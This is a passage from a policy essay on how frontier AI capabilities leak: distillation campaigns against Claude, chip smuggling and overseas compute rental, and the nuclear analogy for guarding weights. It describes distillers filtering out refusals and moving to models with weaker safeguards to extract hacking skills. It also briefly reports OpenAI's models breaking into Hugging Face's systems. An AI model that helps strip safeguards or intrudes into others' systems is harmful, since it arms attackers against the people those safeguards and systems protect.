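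*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports perhaps the most useful comparison. DeepSeek trained one copy of a Qwen model by trial and error, and another on about 800,000 examples that came mostly from its own larger model, R1. On the same mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47% and the second 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%. For a smaller model, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than trial and error alone. These experiments measured mathematics and similar skills in models that are now old, so they do not show how much of Claude's ability as an agent a Chinese developer could copy.

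Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the examples contain little about those subjects. That would be an important difference from the 2023 result, but Anthropic has not released the data.

If Anthropic is right, distillation spreads risks as well as skills. Like a stolen copy, a distilled model runs without Anthropic's classifiers, and its developer can filter refusals out of the training examples. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from American models. According to Ruberry, Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Mythos at hacking. The order of events suggests that the extraction helped, but Zhipu might have reached that level without it.

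Chinese developers also do original research, some of which they could not have extracted from a model's answers. In *DeepSeek-V2* (2024), DeepSeek introduced a new design for the part of a model that keeps track of earlier text, cutting that part's memory use by 93%. Querying Claude doesn't reveal its internal design. Toner considers Chinese AI scientists innovative and thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

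Her view fits the evidence better than the claim by the NSA, CISA and FBI that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The agencies infer this from the scale of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies wanted the data but doesn't measure how much it improved their models. A developer that distils an American model and then trains its own further by trial and error could overtake the model it distilled. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", but that would be roughly true only of a developer that did nothing but distil.

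### Defences and what they cost honest users

Distillers stand out when hundreds of coordinated accounts ask tens of thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill, though no single question identifies them. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, ask suspicious customers to prove their identity, and share what they find. Banning accounts one by one achieves little. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that were banned. Anthropic now tries to identify the company behind a network and ban everything connected with it.

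Toner warns that these measures will also catch legitimate customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to distillers. A classifier that catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 distillers' accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones. The real proportions are unknown, but as long as distillers are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate customers.

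Providers can also make their answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which also makes it harder for honest users to check where the reasoning went wrong. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That seems riskier than banning them, because a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

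Safeguards can protect a particular model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable 5 because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, where it thought the safeguards were weaker. One company's defences may therefore shift extraction to its competitors' models. For this reason, Toner wants the Justice Department to confirm that companies can coordinate their defences without breaking competition law. Company lawyers currently advise them to limit such coordination.

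In April the White House argued in a memo that companies relying on distillation were in a fragile position because detection would improve (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). Anthropic's figures have grown since then, which suggests that detection has not yet made distillation impractical.

### How smuggled chips reach China

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and other firms build them into servers and sell them worldwide. A smuggler usually sets up or hires a company in a country that is allowed to buy the chips, and this company orders servers, naming itself or another local firm as the end user. Once the servers arrive, someone repacks them, describes them as ordinary computer parts and sends them on to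 China, sometimes through another country. Khan's suppliers used front companies in Dubai in much the same way.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers had claimed the chips were for customers in America, Taiwan or Thailand, and that warehouse workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels bearing an invented company's name.

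A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia served as a front for Chinese buyers and bought about $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which went to China within a few weeks in 2025. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to fool inspectors who came to check that the real ones were still there.

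Prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who got caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of the total: between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Within that range, smuggling could have been anything from a minor to a major source of China's compute.

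The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $30,000 to $40,000, that would be 25,000 to 33,000 chips, or 100,000 to 130,000 a year. This is close to the median estimate for 2024, but buyers on the black market may have paid more per chip, which would make the total lower.

It is even harder to tell which models were trained on the smuggled chips. According to Just Security, a senior American official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, then Nvidia's fastest chips. The government has not published its evidence.

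For years Nvidia played down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, but senators indicated they would keep investigating.

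American law allows some sales. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case instead of normally refusing them. That reduces the incentive to smuggle H200s, but not Blackwells.

The government can also put a company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Listed companies have still developed strong models. Zhipu, on the list since January 2025, released GLM-5.3 in 2026. Just Security reports that some listed Chinese companies set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions. The United States wrote a rule to cover subsidiaries automatically, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

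### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also use advanced chips without bringing them into China. It can rent them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, send its training data there and get back the finished weights. Some companies have physically carried the data to Southeast Asia. Export controls traditionally apply to where goods go, so this was mostly legal for a long time, and there were no smuggled servers to find.

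A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This gives the US government some control over how foreign data centres use American chips.

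The rule will be difficult to enforce. A data-centre operator can see how much computing power its customers use, but may not know who controls them. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company, as MiniMax allegedly did to collect other people's conversations with Claude, or spread its work over several operators. But training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which is harder to hide than a few thousand accounts querying a model. An operator that breaks the rule also risks losing access to new chips.

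Renting overseas compute seems to matter a great deal to at least one Chinese developer, Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that compute entirely.

### How the two sides read the evidence

Each of these routes leaves a developer short of something that another can supply:

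| Route | What it supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Worked examples, reasoning and grades for particular skills | A strong student model, and compute to train and run it |
| Smuggled chips | Compute that the owner controls | Data, training methods, and the maker's support and repairs |
| Rented chips | Compute without the risk of importing it | Control, since the operator or a new rule can cut it off |

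Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. In its view, Chinese developers progressed quickly partly because they extracted American capabilities, so their progress does not prove that the controls failed. It adds that large-scale extraction itself needs advanced chips. But this argument can explain almost any outcome, because someone could attribute a lag in Chinese models to the controls and any catching up to distillation. Testing it would require measuring how much of the progress came from distillation, which nobody outside the Chinese companies has done.

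Opponents of US chip export controls think they mainly encourage China to manage without American chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in 2025, though his company has an interest in selling to China. China's commerce ministry says Washington wants a monopoly over computing power. Opponents can also point to strong Chinese models and widespread smuggling as signs that the controls don't work.

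But companies would not pay to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they had enough good ones at home. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Zhipu publicly asked for help in February 2026 because it was short of computing resources. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. Chinese developers are short of chips, though they have still built good models.

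The November rule may provide better evidence. If it cuts off most rented compute and Moonshot's releases slow as the company expects, that would be a strong sign that access to American chips matters. If Moonshot keeps its old pace, it may have found other chips or learned to do more with fewer, and outsiders will have trouble telling which.

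## Where the comparison between nuclear and AI leakage holds and where it fails

Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, so people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, in reply to critics who say the two technologies differ too much. The table compares model weights with fissile material and with designs such as those in the Tinner files, which Swiss investigators seized from a family in Khan's network.

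| | Fissile material | Weapon and centrifuge designs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible | Minutes, for digital files | Hours or days, because the files are large |
| Does a loss show up? | Yes, if the accounts are good enough | No | No, though the transfer may leave traces |
| What the recipient still needs | A design, workshops and specialists | Uranium, and years of engineering | Enough chips and some software engineers |
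| Useful life | Practically unlimited | Decades | Months |
| Authorised holders | Nine armed states and a few others | Those states and some enrichment companies | A handful of companies |
| The state's part in a leak | Complicity, failed controls or collapse | The same | More likely to be the thief than the holder |
| Tracing | Composition can point to a source | Experts can recognise a design | Easy with the file in hand, otherwise very hard |
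| Reversing | Police can seize it and plants can dilute it | Impossible once copies spread | Impossible once copies spread |

### Weights are closer to the Tinner files than to uranium

Material accountancy has no direct counterpart in AI, because copying a model's weights leaves the developer's own copies intact. A developer can list its copies and record who opens them, but that will not reveal a copy on someone else's server. It can also monitor the data leaving its network, but this catches a theft only while it is happening.

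If a model's weights leaked, no one could be sure of recovering every copy. The Swiss government ordered the Tinner files destroyed, yet forgotten photocopies later turned up in its own prosecutors' archive. A two-terabyte model is about four times the size of everything the Swiss destroyed, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive. The United States could remove the danger at a Kazakh warehouse by flying the uranium out, but nobody can do that with weights once they have spread. This is why the Centre for Future Generations says that open-weight models have "no undo button".

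Stolen model weights are more dangerous than stolen warhead designs in one respect, because they work almost immediately. Libya had drawings of a warhead but no enriched uranium to put in one. A stolen model already contains the results of its training, so the recipient needs only chips and fairly ordinary engineering skill to run it. Tacit knowledge matters much more for training the next model.

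Chips are physical, as uranium is, but they are more like centrifuges because they make the valuable product and can be used again to make more. Hatz cites two limits that Sastry and colleagues found when they compared compute with uranium: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no close nuclear parallel. Someone who obtains the weights does not need the thousands of chips that trained them.

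The uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). A group that cannot get enough chips to run today's best model may be able to run an equally good one next year.

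### States as thieves

The routes to nuclear terrorism that the National Academies describe all involve a state that hands over nuclear material, fails to guard it or collapses, because states hold nearly all of it. Private companies hold the weights of frontier AI models, so the weights could leak even from a country with an honest and competent government. The main worry with stolen uranium is that a terrorist group will get it, but the likely recipients of stolen weights are the most capable states, which AI developers admit they cannot keep out.

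Leaks are harder to deter with AI than with nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press argued that states won't give terrorists nuclear weapons because investigators would probably identify the sponsor. Investigators can compare uranium samples, as they did when they matched the sample from Landshut to the larger seizure in Prague. They could identify stolen weights just as surely by comparing the numbers, but a state can run the weights in its own data centre without ever showing them to anyone.

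For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The leaders ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from theft and sabotage as the most important measure. Such a strategy would need good intelligence about what rivals have taken, because the stolen file might never be found.

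### How long a stolen model stays useful

Khan got access to the German G-2 centrifuge design in 1974. After 2000, Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges derived from it, and North Korea was probably using such centrifuges in 2010. The design was still worth buying because weapon-grade uranium has not changed since 1974, though newer centrifuges produce it faster. A stolen AI model, by contrast, loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally good one.

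*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of how long that takes. Raschka took the best open-weight models' scores on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Several leading open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they were released.

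Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average gap between January and May 2026 at four months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be more reliable.

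Open models are also further behind at hacking than Raschka's general figure suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short tasks, and nearly seven months before it on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

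If these gaps persist, a thief who copied a frontier model on its release day would have roughly three to seven months before an equivalent was free to download. But the gap depends partly on leakage. Chinese developers publish the strongest open models, and some of these developers have distilled American models, so better defences against distillation might lengthen the gap. It would also grow if those developers stopped publishing their weights.

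### When a few months matter

RAND models a standard operation by a leading state as lasting a year. A spy who spent a year stealing one AI model would probably end up with something no better than what anyone could by then download for free. However, skilled intruders often stay inside a network for years, and one who did so at a frontier developer could copy each new model as it appeared. The short useful life of a model therefore reduces the value of a single theft much more than the value of lasting access.

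Even a few months' lead can be valuable in computer security, because defenders can use the newest models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. A theft could remove that lead. The gap can also be much larger on the hardest tasks than it is on average. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in a browser component. The most capable closed models used an average of 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

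The published gaps compare only publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a thief who copied an unreleased model might get a longer lead. Some of what a model produces would stay useful after the model lost its lead. For example, a secret method for breaking encryption would still work on old intercepted messages after everyone had a better model.

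A lead might also grow if AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI. A state that expected this might consider even a few months' lead worth great risk. So far open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier, which suggests leads are not yet growing in this way, at least among released models.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose relying on AI nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI through measures such as chip export controls, developer licences and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because the methods are widely known, training costs little by a government's standards, and the cost keeps falling.

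Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If safety depends on keeping weights secret, a single leak can destroy it. If everyone relies on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent or limit harm when dangerous abilities spread. This includes early warning systems, whistleblower protections and better defensive tools. They would also cautiously promote open models, though they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

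*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so the essay argues that controls can delay its spread by a few months at most.

The measured gaps support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions would delay the spread of AI capabilities by only months. Their contrast with nuclear weapons is less well supported, because enrichment was not such a firm barrier either. If Kemp is right that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, nuclear export controls also mainly delayed proliferation. That delay was still useful in Libya, which gave up its programme before it had enriched any uranium. Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile in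 AI depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that giving defenders more time could help.

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about computer security is harder to accept. They expect automated tools for finding flaws to help defenders more than attackers, as earlier tools did. But Epoch AI's list includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can exploit any delay between a fix's release and its installation, and hospitals and schools often update slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that such places are poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it, but resilience can't protect them unless someone pays for it.

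They make a better argument about weapons. Information about biological weapons is already online, they say, so governments should guard the materials and equipment, whether or not attackers use AI. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion about nuclear terrorism. Guarding materials works well against a nuclear bomb because a terrorist group cannot make fissile material. It is less reassuring for pathogens, which can reproduce.

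### The case for guarding chips and weights

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue instead that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and their recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should. The chips could also report their own location and shut down in a forbidden country.

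Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set a more modest goal for developers, which is to keep model weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They think it implausible that developers could keep out a superpower. Trying could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also expect rival states to deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and that threat would be weaker if the projects were perfectly secure.

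Their chip proposals address a real weakness in inspections. Smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers, and a chip that reported its location would be harder to fake than a server. They also support chip controls by citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its benchmark results.

However, that correlation matters most to someone who wants to train a frontier model, usually a state or a large company. A terrorist group can instead download an open model a few months later and run it on far fewer chips. Denying uranium to terrorists works because they cannot enrich their own, but AI developers publish trained models that are ready to use. Chip controls are therefore better suited to slowing rival states than to stopping the "rogue actors" they are meant to stop in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

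Another of its proposals, that countries agree not to publish the weights of models with the abilities of an expert virologist, does address this problem. Such an agreement would achieve little without China, whose companies publish the most capable open models. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear work, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China's commerce ministry already describes the chip controls in much the same way.

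The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that other superpowers may steal weights. They disagree mainly about open models. For abilities that open models already have, the evidence favours resilience, because nobody can recall the copies. For a new and dangerous ability, delay is more useful, provided defenders have a definite use for the extra months.

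### Whether restrictions can make AI less safe

Gomes argues that restricting access moves risky activity out of sight, because people who cannot use a monitored service turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models they run themselves. Gomes cites the chip smuggling cases and a Gartner survey of 302 security managers, 69% of whom suspected or knew that their staff were using banned AI tools. The survey is weak evidence about states or criminals, since breaking an office rule is easy. The smuggling cases show that some buyers evade the controls, but those buyers may still get fewer chips than they would without the controls.

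In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. That gives allies good reason to rely on open models, which American officials cannot switch off and many of which are Chinese.

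Defenders do use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because Hugging Face has plenty of AI engineers and a hospital may have none.

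AISI stresses that the developer of an open model cannot monitor its users, ban them or improve the safeguards on copies they already have. So Gomes's warning applies best to restrictions that push legitimate users away from monitored services. Protecting weights from theft does not cut off any customers, although it may slow the developer's own staff.

### What an AI version of Nunn-Lugar would pay for

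Nunn-Lugar paid for security that Russia could not or would not afford in the 1990s. Frontier developers have far more money, though competition gives each a reason to skimp on security. If a government paid for security that a company would have bought anyway, the company could spend the savings on building models faster. Critics of Nunn-Lugar similarly complained that it freed Russian money for weapons. Public money makes more sense for research and equipment that no company would develop alone.

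The leaders who advised Gekker and colleagues put several such projects among their ten most important, including confidential computing, partnerships to share the cost of security between government and companies, methods for auditing companies, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights. Their top choices for value for money were cheaper: a shared library of security tools and guidance, standards for realistic test attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI developers. They disclose that their recommendations could expand its market, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

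The hardware module, which RAND also proposed in 2024, is the best candidate for public funding because every developer could use the design but none has much reason to pay for all of it. It would do nothing about distillation, researchers who change jobs, or models developers choose to publish.

A government could also require better security instead of paying for it. Nunn-Lugar's history suggests that such a mandate should let engineers fit the protection to each site. Work at Russian sites went faster when specialists from both sides designed the protection for each building, and it stalled at the most sensitive sites after Washington imposed standard rules. A law could state which attackers a developer must be able to stop and let its engineers decide how.

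### Secrecy law

The Atomic Energy Act allows the United States to classify nuclear research even when private scientists do the work. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat this as a precedent for AI but expect constitutional problems. Courts would probably see a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, a government block on speech before it happens. To justify one, the government must show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

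Restrictions on releasing weights would be easier to defend than restrictions on publishing algorithms. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which people use to communicate ideas, but not weights. The question is unsettled, and Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could restrict the release of weights. The government earlier tried to control encryption software, an attempt Kapoor and Narayanan recall, but backed down after court rulings and a change of policy.

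Nuclear history gives mixed evidence on whether scientific secrecy works. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key AI ideas would leak even under security like that at Los Alamos, which Soviet spies penetrated. But Mark and Scher describe a case where secrecy worked. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Withholding a single result can therefore be valuable if a rival makes the mistake it would have corrected. In AI, the withheld result might come from an expensive experiment, but outside safety researchers would not see it either.

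### The audits due under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, could give outsiders their first regular look at how companies guard their models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know exactly what standards to meet.

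An auditor with enough access could check how many copies of the weights exist, who has opened them and whether anyone reads the logs. These checks would be AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material accountancy, and they could help settle disputes such as Anthropic's objection that RAND assessed its security from outside. But they could not prove that no copy had left the company. The companies will also choose and hire their own auditors, whereas a nuclear plant's owner cannot choose its IAEA inspectors. The audits will do little against theft unless the January standards cover the security of weights.

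### Working with a rival

Through Nunn-Lugar, the United States also helped a former enemy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that it could urge China to guard its AI chips, just as it wanted Russia to guard its uranium, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have them. But Washington is trying to keep the best chips out of China, so it is in an awkward position to advise China on guarding them.

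Technical help would be awkward too. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An American engineer who helped secure a Chinese data centre would learn a lot about how to break into it.

An agreement not to publish the most dangerous models would require less trust, because either government could download and test whatever the other country's companies released, without sending inspectors. A violation would be easy to detect, but only after the weights were public.
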